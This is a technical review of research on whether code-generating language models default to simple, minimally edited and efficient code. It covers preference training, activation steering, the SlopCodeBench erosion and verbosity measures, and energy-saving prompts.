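The size of an adapter is a poor guide to whether it holds a preference or a skill. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought an eight-billion-parameter model to 91 percent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by training only 13 parameters. Solving mathematics problems is normally considered a skill. By comparison, minimal editing doesn't look especially compact, since the smallest adapter trained for it left most of the excess editing in place. However, the two experiments used different models and kinds of adapter, so the sizes aren't directly comparable.

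The mathematical ability may already have been there too. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that adapters covering less than half a percent of a model's parameters matched the gains from reinforcement learning on two mathematics benchmarks. It argues that such training mostly selects among steps the model could already produce. If so, small adapters suggest that training drew on existing abilities in mathematics as much as in tidy repairs.

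There are better reasons to think that the model already had the ability. In the rerun, training hardly changed the share of bugs the model fixed, whereas a new debugging skill should have raised that share. Two of the methods drew their training pairs from the model's own attempts, which included repairs of different sizes for the same program. Qwen3-14B, a larger related model, made much smaller repairs when prompted to. A model that can do something on request but doesn't do it by default is a good candidate for training that changes its preference.

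The reward measures distance from the code the user supplied, so it favors small changes rather than simple code. If the supplied code is convoluted, the minimal repair leaves it convoluted. The trained model's repairs added less cognitive complexity, 0.113 points on average in the rerun compared with 0.425 before training, but making fewer edits of any kind would have the same effect.

Zhu and colleagues tried to reward simplicity directly by combining edit distance with cognitive complexity in the reward. The resulting repairs added 0.769 points of complexity, four times as much as with the standard reward and slightly more than with a reward for passing tests alone. They suggest that cognitive complexity is too coarse a measure for such local repairs. Many repairs of a one-token bug add no branches, so tidy and untidy repairs often get the same score.

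The study also didn't measure whether the programs the model wrote from scratch became simpler. It used LiveCodeBench to check that the model could still write working programs, and counted only how many passed. The training may have simplified all of the model's code, or only its repairs. Comparing the length and branching of the LiveCodeBench answers before and after training would have helped to show which.

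The study also did not test whether the model would set aside its preference for small edits when a larger change was needed. The number of faults varied from one to ten, so the model had to adjust the size of its repairs. But the reward always penalized edits beyond the minimal repair, even if a missing check would have justified them. A programmer who follows a norm of minimal change would still make a bigger edit when the user's code has a second, more serious problem, and the experiment provides no evidence that the trained model would.

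### Training for short and simple programs

Yin and colleagues studied code written from scratch, which the repair study left out. They took problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises and contest problems, and gathered 120,833 solutions that passed the tests, written by people and by three language models. For each problem, they paired the solution with the lowest cyclomatic complexity with the one with the highest, which gave 3,392 pairs. They also built a separate set of 3,349 pairs by matching the shortest solution with the longest, measured in tokens.

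They then trained six models of one to seven billion parameters in three ways: by imitating the simpler or shorter solution of each pair, by direct preference optimisation on the pairs, and by both in sequence. They tested the models on 500 other APPS problems, with five attempts at each, and compared every passing program with a reference solution from the collection. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B.

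| Training | Less complex than the reference | Shorter than the reference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 43.3% |
| Preference pairs only | 63.2% | 49.7% |
| Imitation only | 96.2% | 94.9% |
| Imitation, then preference pairs | 97.6% | 97.7% |

The other models showed a similar pattern. After imitation, at least 96 percent of each model's passing programs were less complex than the reference, compared with between 10 and 46 percent before. The figures for the weakest models are unreliable. The smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, originally solved only 7 of the 500 problems in five attempts, so its starting rate of 10 percent is based on at most 35 programs.

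Since the percentages cover only passing programs, training could have raised them by changing which problems a model solved. To check this, Yin and colleagues compared solutions only on problems that all four versions of a model had solved. The version trained by imitation and then on preference pairs most often wrote the best solution, so the gains don't come only from a change in which problems were solved.

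Learning to write simpler code did not make Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solve fewer problems either. Before training, it solved 104 of the 500 problems in five attempts. After imitation training, it wrote a passing program simpler than the reference for 114 problems, so it solved at least that many. The training examples were correct solutions to similar problems, so the model probably got better at solving such problems while learning to write simpler code.

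Imitation worked far better here than in the repair study, but the tests were very different. Yin and colleagues trained and tested their models on problems from the same collection, which is similar to testing a repair model on familiar faults, where imitation also did best. They did not test the models on another programming language or on adding a feature to an existing project, so the models may have learned to write compact contest answers but still write bulky code elsewhere.

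Their pairs also always favoured the extreme. The shortest of many correct solutions isn't necessarily the one a colleague would want to maintain, and it may share other features with the rest of the preferred set, such as dense one-line expressions. Since the shorter solution always won, the training contained no case in which a few extra lines were worth having. (The researchers also built pairs for speed, in a separate set, so no model had to weigh speed against simplicity.)

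Both studies are limited as evidence about norms. Zhu and colleagues tested whether a trained habit carries over to new cases, but only for repairs, and Yin and colleagues looked at new programs, but only of a familiar kind. Both show that training on a few thousand programs can shift a model's default a long way, which makes a commercial model's default behaviour weaker evidence of what it is able to write.

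### Pushing on a model's internal activity

Steering can change a model's output without changing its parameters. At each layer of the network, the model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. A "direction" is another list of the same length. During generation, the software adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state, and the later layers carry on from the altered numbers:

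new state = old state + strength × direction

Researchers usually find a direction by running the model on examples that have a property and examples that lack it, then comparing the hidden states. A common choice for steering is the mean difference, which is the average hidden state over the first set minus the average over the second.

In *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, Gao, He and colleagues (2026) used a related method to find directions for many comments, clear names and low cyclomatic complexity. They started with 300 short Python exercises and wrote contrasting versions of the solutions. In one pair for complexity, both versions reverse the words in a sentence. The simple version uses one line of built-in functions, while the other loops over the words and inserts each at the front of a list. The method keeps the three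 directions at right angles to each other, so pushing the state towards clear names, for example, doesn't also move it along the direction for comments.

Oddly, the method subtracts the average difference between the two kinds of example before looking for a direction, although other researchers steer with that average. It then finds the main way the pairs' differences vary around it. The resulting directions may not point from complex code to simple code, so the case for them depends on their effects when used to steer the model.

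Gao and colleagues measured the effect of steering mostly by asking three models of 13 or 14 billion parameters questions about code, such as whether a given program's complexity was low, and recording the probability of the right answer. That probability rose with stronger steering, but the right answer was usually "yes", so a direction that made the model more agreeable would also have raised it. Steering also raised the probability of readable code relative to less readable versions of the same code, and this shift was statistically significant for all three properties in all three models. This result is closer to a change in what the models would write, but the study didn't measure the complexity of programs they wrote while being steered.

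Gao and colleagues also tested correctness with multiple-choice questions, in which the models had to pick the correct program out of four. The probability of picking it fell as the steering got stronger. At the settings the researchers recommend, with all three directions active, it fell by 0.79 percent for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, 0.95 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.28 percent for CodeLlama. These losses are small, but the effect on the pass rate of generated code could be larger, because writing a correct program is a different task from recognising one.

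Weak steering probably gives the best trade-off between the benefit and the damage to a model's other abilities. Earlier work that Gao and colleagues cite found that the benefit grows in proportion to the steering strength, while the damage grows with the square of the strength. Halving the strength would therefore keep half of the benefit but only a quarter of the damage.

There is more direct evidence that steering can change generated code, but it concerns the choice of language and library rather than simplicity. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) used mean differences in activations to steer three models towards particular programming languages and libraries. The models' choices shifted substantially when the prompt named no preference, and sometimes even when it asked for something else. Stronger steering could make the output worse.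 A habit such as importing NumPy may therefore be partly adjustable through a single direction, but this doesn't show that the habit reflects a norm about dependencies.

### Why a direction that works may not be the one the model uses

Researchers can also use a direction to read the hidden state, by multiplying each number in the state by the matching number in the direction and adding up the results. If the total is reliably higher for simple programs than for complex ones, the direction is a good "probe" for simplicity. But a good probe may not match the model's own notion of simplicity, and pushing the hidden state along it may not be the best way to get simpler code.

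The best direction for detecting simplicity can be a poor one for steering, as an example with two numbers shows. Suppose a is the sum of a program's simplicity (1 or 0) and a number for its topic, and b is the topic number alone. Reading only a is unreliable because topic can affect it more than simplicity does. The difference a − b equals the simplicity exactly, so the best probe is the direction (1, −1). But suppose the later layers write simpler code when a rises, and use b to keep track of the topic. Steering along (1, −1) then raises a but also lowers b, which disturbs the topic without making the code any simpler. If topics are equally common among simple and non-simple programs, the difference between the two groups' means is (1, 0), and steering along it raises a without changing b.

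Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on a whole range of directions between the two. They computed each one as

direction ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × mean difference

where Σ describes how the hidden states vary within each group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a setting. A small λ corrects for the variation, which gives (1, −1) in the example, and a very large one gives the mean difference, (1, 0). The researchers compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

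In three models, the best direction for reading truthfulness or sentiment was never the best for steering it. The best steering direction was always closer to the mean difference. The same ordering appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the models' answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the mean difference did, but for sentiment it steered about as well.

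Neither concept concerns code, but *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for code security. A trained probe's direction was worse than the mean difference at steering a model away from vulnerable code, for every type of weakness studied.

Even a probe's accuracy depends on how researchers build it. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for finding a direction in a model's internal representations that picks the one correct program out of four. With Qwen2.5-Coder on BigCodeBench tasks, an earlier method succeeded 41 percent of the time and the best new one 77 percent. On HumanEval, that new method reached only 58 percent, while another reached 79 percent.

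Ribeiro and colleagues also tried to isolate correctness using pairs of programs that differed only in one small fault. On BigCodeBench, the resulting directions separated such pairs very accurately but did not work for ranking ordinary attempts at a task. In the pair of programs that reverse a sentence, the simpler one is also shorter and relies more on built-in functions, so a simplicity direction drawn from such pairs might track any of these properties. Matching the programs more closely would help separate simplicity from the others, but the direction, like the correctness directions, might then work only on closely matched programs.

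Finding a direction that steers generated code towards simplicity would not show whether the model tends to write simple code without steering. If adding a direction makes a model answer in French, we learn that it can write French, but not that it already tended to. Some outputs are also easy to change. In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered Llama towards admitting ignorance, and the share of "I don't know" answers among its uncertain errors rose by 44 percentage points. A random direction with the same side effects raised it by 7 points. If a model is almost equally likely to write a short function or a long one, steering unrelated to simplicity might also change which one it writes.

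To show that a model relies on a direction when it isn't being steered, researchers would need two results. First, the model's hidden state should lie further along the direction before it writes simple code than before it writes complex code, including on tasks unlike those used to find the direction. Second, removing the hidden state's component along that direction should make the code more complex without making it worse in other ways. Gao and colleagues only steered their models towards readable code, so their experiment can't show whether the models would have written less readable code without these directions.

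## Agents that extend their own programs

The training and steering experiments dealt with code that a model writes or repairs in one go. Programmers also have to keep a program simple while they add to it. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, tested whether coding agents do this by having them extend their own programs several times. ("Slop" is slang for low-quality code in large amounts.)

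The benchmark splits 36 problems into 196 stages, with three to eight stages per problem. At the first stage, the agent writes a program from a description. At each later stage, it receives a new requirement and the code it wrote before, but no record of the earlier conversation, so it has to work out how the program works from the code.

The descriptions cover only what a user of the program would see, such as commands and outputs, so the agent chooses the functions and files itself. It never sees the tests. Each stage's tests include those from all earlier stages, so the agent fails a stage if a new feature breaks an old one. The researchers tested 15 models on Python versions of the problems, and none fully solved every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, fully solving 14.8 percent of the stages.

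### An early choice in a code-search tool

One problem asks for a command-line tool that searches a folder of source code, in five stages:

1. Find exact text or text patterns in Python files.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too.
3. Find code by its structure, using patterns with placeholders.
4. Add rules for selecting parts of the code, and automatic fixes.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

At the first stage, the program can check directly for Python's file ending:

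```python
if path.suffix == ".py":
    search(path, rules)
```

It can also look up the ending in a table:

```python
LANGUAGES = {".py": "python"}

language = LANGUAGES.get(path.suffix)
if language:
    search(path, language, rules)
```

The table looks excessive for one language. The second stage adds only nine entries to the table but requires rewriting the direct check. That rewrite is small, though, so a programmer who follows the principle "You aren't gonna need it" could reasonably start with the direct check.

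Choices at the third stage matter more. Searching for text works the same way in every language, but a pattern such as `print($X)` should match any call to `print` with one argument, whatever the spacing. The tool therefore has to parse the code. If the agent writes one matching routine that works on parsed code from any language, it mostly just has to add three parsers at the fifth stage. If it writes separate matching code for each language, it has to add three more copies, and any bug in the shared logic has to be fixed in six places. In one solution that Orlanski and colleagues reproduce, one function had grown to 117 lines by the fifth stage, with branches for every kind of rule inside one loop.

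The agent could have predicted some of this. The first description requires every result to name its language and lets each rule list its languages, although "python" is the only allowed value. Those details make little sense unless more languages are coming. The description gives no equally clear sign that searching by structure is coming.

### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10, the same limit that McCabe advised. Orlanski and colleagues first give each function a "mass":

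mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = total mass of functions with complexity above 10 / total mass of all functions

Here is an example with three functions:

| Function | Cyclomatic complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `main` | 16 | 100 | 16 × 10 = 160 |
| `load_rules` | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| `print_match` | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |

Only `main` is above the limit, so the erosion is 160/200 = 0.80. Suppose the next feature needs four more decision points. If the agent adds them to `main` in 21 new lines, the mass of `main` rises to 20 × 11 = 220 and the erosion to 220/260 = 0.85. If the agent writes a separate 25-line function with a complexity of 5, the erosion falls to 160/225 = 0.71, ignoring the line in `main` that calls it. Both programs have the same number of decision points, so erosion measures how branching is distributed across functions rather than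 the total amount.

Because the limit is sharp, splitting the original `main` into two functions with complexities of 8 and 9 would reduce the erosion from 0.80 to 0 without removing any branches. The split would help a reader only if each half made sense by itself.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code / all lines of code

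A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once. If a 100-line program has 20 wasteful lines and 15 duplicated lines, and 5 lines are both, its verbosity is 30/100 = 0.30. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, gives examples of wasteful patterns on its public leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*. One is writing `a < b and b < c` where Python allows `a < b < c`. Another is spelling out logic that the built-in `min` or `max` provides.

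### How the programs changed

Erosion rose in 77 percent of the runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Programs usually gain complex functions as they grow, so that increase alone would be weak evidence. But erosion is a share, so it doesn't have to rise with program size.

Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of the clearest cases on a problem called `forge`, where the task is to build a tool for managing computing resources. The program's `main` function grew at each of the eight stages, from 38 lines to 240, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. The program first used `argparse`, Python's standard tool for reading command-line options, but by the end the agent had replaced it with a hand-written loop. In that loop, each of seven options had two branches, one for the form `--role admin` and one for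 `--role=admin`. The pairs followed the same template, but the agent never moved them into a shared function.

Of the two parts of verbosity, duplication grew by 96 percent over the stages, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3 percent. The programs became more verbose mainly because the agents repeated logic that the programs already contained.

### When small edits add up

Zhu and colleagues also tested four of the models in their repair study, with almost the reverse results. The table gives the models' excess edit distance in that study, with reasoning off or at its minimum, next to their results on SlopCodeBench.

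| Model | Excess edits in repairs | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.070 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.079 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

The models that changed the least code in a repair wrote the most eroded programs, and the two results may be connected. The smallest edit that adds a feature is often one more branch in an existing function, while keeping a program well organised sometimes requires moving code that already works. A model that strongly tends to leave working code alone could therefore do well on repairs and badly when extending its own programs. The evidence is thin, since the four models come from only two companies and each ran in its own company's coding tool. Still, changing little and keeping a program simple are different norms, and they can conflict over a long task.

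### The comparison with human repositories

Orlanski and colleagues also applied both measures to 473 Python repositories written mostly by people.

| | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' programs, all stages | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Human repositories, latest version | 0.19 | 0.34 |

Only 18 of the repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. Popularity made little difference to erosion, which averaged 0.33 in hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and 0.37 in projects with at least 10,000 stars.

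But the repositories contain different kinds of software from the benchmark. They include web frameworks and scientific libraries, which offer many separate functions to other programmers. The benchmark's programs interpret commands or requests and pass each one to the right code, and that branching can easily become concentrated in one place. No human programmers attempted the 36 problems, so part of the gap may come from the type of program.

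The list of wasteful patterns may also favour people, because the researchers based it partly on habits they had seen in agents' code. It could miss wasteful habits that are more typical of people. Some duplication is also a reasonable design choice. The `transformers` library has a verbosity of 0.45, about the same as the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

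The growth rates are harder to compare. Agents' erosion grew by 0.0264 per step and their verbosity by 0.0144, compared with medians of 0.0053 and 0.0022 for the repositories. A step for an agent is a new set of requirements, while a step for a repository is the time between two of up to 30 saved versions that the researchers picked at random from its history, which could be an afternoon or several years. Large repositories also change slowly relative to their size, since even a big feature is a small part of a million lines.

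Counting how many projects got worse avoids some of these problems. Erosion rose in 53 percent of the repositories, compared with 77 percent of the agents' runs. Verbosity rose in 68 percent of the repositories and 75.5 percent of the runs, a much smaller difference. The agents therefore stand out more for concentrating complexity than for becoming verbose.

### An instruction against wasteful code

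In the standard runs, Orlanski and colleagues asked the agent for a program that "100% solves the specification" and told it that this was all it needed to do. They also tried a prompt that told the agent to write clean code without "god functions" (functions that do nearly everything) and to avoid habits such as unusual defensive checks, variables used only once, deep nesting and long chains of if and else. The table shows each result without and with this instruction.

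| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages fully solved | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

With the instruction, GPT-5.5's erosion was well below the average for the human repositories, and its verbosity was close to theirs. This weakens the objection about types of program, because the same problems don't require complexity to pile up. It also shows that GPT-5.5 could spread out its branching but mostly didn't by default.

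Some of the improvement was almost guaranteed, because the prompt named several of the faults that the measures count. A model that followed the prompt would score better even if its code were no easier to read. The researchers did not ask programmers to compare the programs.

GPT-5.5 wrote cleaner code but fully solved only 18 of the 196 stages, down from 29. That count can exaggerate the loss, because later stages also run the old tests, so one early mistake can make all of them fail. When only the tests for the current stage count, the share of stages solved fell from 28.1 to 24.0 percent. The number of fully solved stages did not fall for GPT-5.3 Codex and fell by three for GPT-5.4. The paper lists one run for each combination of model and prompt here, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

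The instruction mostly improved the code's starting quality and didn't stop the decline. Under the alternative prompts, quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per stage. Only GPT-5.4's code was better at the end than at the start. Over a problem of average length, the decline adds up to about 6 percentage points, much less than the 28 points by which the instruction reduced GPT-5.5's average erosion.

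From the second stage on, the prompt told the agent to "Focus only on adding in the new features/changes below", which discourages reorganising older code and may have contributed to the decline. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5's erosion was higher, at 0.29, with another prompt that lacked this instruction. That prompt included most of the same list of bad habits, and told the agent to plan before coding and to refactor (reorganise the code without changing what it does) at the end of each stage. With it, GPT-5.5 fully solved only 8.2 percent of the stages.

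### Newer models

By November 2026, Snorkel AI had added results for several models released after the paper. The table includes two older models for comparison.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Stages fully solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
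| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 15.3% | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Verbosity has improved more clearly than erosion. GPT-6 Astra's code at extra-high effort was less verbose than the average human repository, but it had higher erosion than GPT-5.5's. GPT-6 Sol had one of the highest erosion scores of any model.

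All three models tested at two levels of reasoning effort wrote code with lower erosion and verbosity at the higher level. For Opus 5.5, erosion fell from 0.70 to 0.50, but the model fully solved slightly fewer stages and each stage cost about four times as much. The structure of an agent's code therefore depends considerably on reasoning effort, a setting that does not change the model's parameters.

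One weakness of these results is that the leaderboard doesn't state which prompt each run used, and some of its older entries match the paper's runs that included the instruction against wasteful code. The leaderboard also gives only averages over all stages, so the newer models' code may start cleaner and still decline just as fast. Verbosity scores also depend on how the researchers compute them. An earlier leaderboard from Snorkel AI gave 0.36 for what appears to be the same Opus 4.7 run that now has 0.48.

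Kadam found that, across thirteen current models, those that solved more tasks on DeepSWE, a set of long software-engineering tasks, had lower erosion on SlopCodeBench, with a correlation of −0.97. Some of the models solved fewer than a fifth of the DeepSWE tasks, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between weak and strong models. The pattern is less consistent among the strongest models, where GPT-6 Sol has high erosion.

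### Why the code gets worse

Poor foresight explains some of the decline, since an agent that doesn't expect more languages may write code that is awkward to extend. But an agent doesn't need foresight to see that seven options in `forge` already have nearly identical pairs of branches. Fowler's version of "You aren't gonna need it" exempts work that makes a program easier to change. An agent follows only half of the advice if it postpones shared code until the code is needed and then doesn't write it.

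The agents may also have been responding sensibly to the request. The standard prompt said that meeting the specification was enough, and none of the prompts said that more requirements would follow. Eroded code also didn't seem to cause the agents much trouble. Erosion had practically no correlation with the pass rate at the next stage (−0.018) and only a weak one with the next stage's cost (0.167). Line count predicted both better (−0.212 and 0.502). A model may cope with a 240-line function more easily than a person can, in which case tidying it up would help the agent little. The benchmark did not measure how much tidying would help a human reader.

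A weakly held norm would also produce this pattern. GPT-5.5 wrote much better-organised programs when asked to, so lack of ability can't explain most of the erosion that occurred by default. A programmer with a strong norm would probably notice the growing `main` function and break it up without a reminder, at least by the fifth or sixth extension. But a programmer might also leave it alone if told that only the specification mattered.

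Orlanski and colleagues never varied what the agents knew about the program's future, so their experiment can't show whether the erosion reflects a weak norm or a sensible response to the task. If agents organised their code better when told that someone would have to maintain it, the erosion under the standard prompt would look more like a judgement about what the job required. If telling them made no difference, habit would be the more likely explanation.

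## Fast code by default and fast code on request

If a request doesn't mention speed, the user may want a plain and slightly slow program, so slow code may be a reasonable response, as untidy code may have been in the erosion experiment. But speed is easier to measure than tidiness, and several studies compare the code models write by default with the code they write when asked for efficiency.

### Why small tests hide slow programs

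This function splits a number into its prime factors:

```python
def prime_factors(n):
    found = []
    divisor = 2
    while n > 1:
        if n % divisor == 0:
            found.append(divisor)
            n //= divisor
        else:
            divisor += 1
    return found
```

A faster version stops once the divisor exceeds the square root of what is left of `n`, because the remainder must then be prime or 1:

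```python
def prime_factors(n):
    found = []
    divisor = 2
    while divisor * divisor <= n:
        if n % divisor == 0:
            found.append(divisor)
            n //= divisor
        else:
            divisor += 1
    if n > 1:
        found.append(n)
    return found
```

For 1,048,576, which is a power of two, the first loop runs 20 times and the second 19 times. For the prime number 1,000,003, the first runs 1,000,002 times and the second 999 times. A test that used only powers of two or only small numbers would show almost no difference between the loops.

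*Performance analysis of AI-generated code* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) opens with this task. GitHub Copilot, Copilot Chat, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder all left out the square-root limit that the human solution included.

The usual measure of speed is running time divided by the running time of a reference solution. It depends on the machine and on what else is running on it. Kadam cites measurements in which running time varied by 12 percent between runs of the same program, while the number of processor instructions varied by 0.03 percent. Instruction counts are steadier, but they give a slow memory access the same weight as a quick addition. Some benchmarks also record peak memory or energy. Ali, Danish and colleagues (2026) point out in their review *Energy-Efficient Code Generation Using Large Language Models* that a shorter running time doesn't guarantee lower energy use. No measurement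 on a single input shows how resource use grows with input size.

Many programming exercises can't be used to tell slow code from fast. For *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) filtered 1,973 LeetCode problems using the running times of past submissions. They dropped problems where the median time was under 10 milliseconds, where fast and slow submissions differed by less than 10 milliseconds, or where the times were too coarse to compare. From the 886 that remained, they chose the 99 where slow submissions took the most time relative to fast ones at each difficulty level. Results on such a set apply to problems where the choice of program affects speed, and often it doesn't.

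### How fast model code is without a request

In early comparisons, models wrote slower code than people. On EffiBench, a set of LeetCode problems, GPT-4's programs took 3.12 times as long on average as the human-written reference solutions. Li and colleagues also found that code from the four older tools they tested was often slower than human code. They traced this to inefficient function calls and loops, poor algorithms and poor use of language features. On EffiBench-X, which covers six languages, the models' code was again slower than that of human experts. According to Kadam's review, the gaps were larger in Java, C++ and Go than in Python, Ruby and JavaScript.

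How slow a model's code looks depends heavily on what it is compared with. *EFFIPAIR* (Hajizadeh and Jana, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini on two benchmarks. Mercury scores a passing program from 0 to 1 by where its running time falls among those of existing solutions, and gives a failing program 0. Dividing the model's score by its pass rate gives an average of 0.93 for its passing programs, close to the fast end. On ENAMEL, where 1 means matching an expert's solution written for speed, the same calculation gives 0.60. The benchmarks also use different tasks, but code that is fast by ordinary standards can still be much slower than an expert's.

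Rua and colleagues compared 13 recent models with each other instead of with people. They gave each model the problem, the programming language and the required format, then measured 9,455 correct programs in seven languages. GPT-6 Astra was the only model that no other model significantly beat on time, memory or energy. The other models' programs took 1.1 to 1.6 times as long to run as GPT-6 Astra's on the LeetCode problems, and 1.2 to 3.6 times as long on ten programs that do heavy computation. Pass rates would not have shown most of these differences, since 12 of the 13 models passed more than 90 percent of their attempts on the LeetCode problems.

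Which model wrote the fastest code also depended on the language. On the LeetCode problems, Claude Opus 5.5 led in Python and PHP, and GPT-6 Astra led in the other five languages. Better knowledge of particular languages could produce that pattern, but a general concern for speed wouldn't by itself.

If models were adopting a norm of efficiency as they improved, stronger models should write faster code. Kadam tested this on thirteen current models, measuring capability by pass rate on recent contest problems. The table shows how closely several qualities of each model's code followed its pass rate.

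| Quality of the code | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per thousand lines | −0.96 |
| Grade from a model acting as judge | 0.90 |
| Share of programs both working and secure | 0.95 |
| Speed, by instruction count (EvalPerf) | 0.22 |
| Speed, by running time (Mercury) | 0.15 |

Stronger models wrote code with fewer maintainability problems, but it wasn't clearly faster. The correlation between model strength and code speed was 0.22. However, with only thirteen models, the data are consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The speed scores may also have had little room to vary. If most models were already near the fast end on Mercury, as GPT-5 mini was, small differences between them are partly noise.

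The result was very different when speed was the task. GSO and SWE-fficiency test how well agents can speed up existing open-source software. When these benchmarks were new, leading agents succeeded on fewer than 5 percent of GSO's tasks, and agents on SWE-fficiency achieved on average less than 23 percent of the experts' speed-up. Across Kadam's current models, scores on the two benchmarks had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the ability to complete long software tasks.

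So the stronger models were much better at making code fast when asked, but their code was hardly faster by default. However, general skill at agent tasks could produce the high correlations without any special knowledge of efficiency, because an agent that speeds up a large project has to find its way around the code, measure its performance and avoid breaking it. A better test would be to give the same models the same problems with and without a request for efficient code.

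### Asking for code that uses less energy

Rekhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Improving the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs through Effective Prompting*. They gave ten models the 878 problems in EffiBench and collected ten programs for each problem and prompt. The plain prompt told the model it was a code developer, showed a worked example and asked for code that passed the sample tests. The researchers tried 21 alternatives on a small sample and kept eight. Some asked for energy-efficient code or listed efficient practices, some showed slow and fast solutions to other problems, and some asked the model to optimise its first answer in a second turn.

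The researchers ran each program many times in a row, read the machine's energy counters, and subtracted what the machine would have used while idle:

energy per run = (measured energy − idle power × time) / number of runs

Suppose 30 runs take 3 seconds and use 240 joules on a machine that draws 50 watts when idle. The machine would have used 150 joules in that time anyway, so each run adds (240 − 150)/30 = 3 joules.

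The comparison covers only the problems that every model solved under every prompt, 537 in Python and 607 in C++. The table shows each model's largest saving under any of the eight prompts.

| Model | Largest saving, Python | Largest saving, C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 50% | 57% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 39% | Mostly small increases |
| MiniMax M3 | 28% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 1.5% |
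| GPT-OSS-120B | 11% | Mostly small increases |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 10% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 10% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 8% | Mostly small increases |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 8% | Mostly small increases |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5% | 1.8% |

Rekhi and colleagues conclude that several models can write leaner code but don't do so consistently unless asked. The Python results for the top three models support this. GPT-5.6 Terra's default code differed little from the code it wrote on request, so either its default code was already fairly lean or the prompts didn't get it to write code as lean as it could.

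The table overstates how well the prompts work, because the best of eight results will often show a saving even if no prompt has a real effect. Results that hold for every model are more informative. Four of the eight prompts reduced energy use for all ten models in Python, by 9 to 15 percent on average, and all four included examples of slow and fast code. Each of the four without examples either saved nothing or increased energy use for at least one model. Li and colleagues also found that examples helped more reliably than asking the model to reason step by step. Good examples may lead a model to use techniques it learned in training, but they may also supply new ones, so part of the gap between default and requested code may not be unused ability.

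The two-turn version of the plain prompt gives a more direct comparison, because the model first answered as usual and then had to optimise that answer. The code's energy use fell by 37 percent for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 28 percent for MiniMax M3, which suggests that these models can write more efficient code than they do by default. But GPT-OSS-120B's code used 74 percent more energy after the request to optimise it. An attempted optimisation can increase energy use, for example if a program builds a large table that it barely uses.

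The savings were also larger on harder problems. In Python, all eight prompts saved 1 to 3 percent on easy problems, but the best saved 28 percent on medium problems and 33 percent on hard ones. Easy problems often have one obvious solution, which leaves little to save.

The C++ results are harder to interpret. A poor algorithm is slow in any language, so if the prompts had often led models to better algorithms, the savings should have appeared in C++ too. For most models they didn't, which suggests that many of the Python savings came from details such as using built-in functions. But the measurements may have hidden some improvements. The researchers compiled each C++ solution into a separate program for every test, so when a test was small, starting the program could account for much of the measured total.

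### When the request makes little difference

*Generating Energy-Efficient Code via Large-Language Models* (Apsan, Stoico and colleagues, 2026) reported much less encouraging results. It measured the energy that Python solutions to nine problems used on a server, a PC and a Raspberry Pi (a very small computer). Human programmers and six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4, wrote the solutions. Prompts about energy sometimes helped, but no prompt was best on all three machines.

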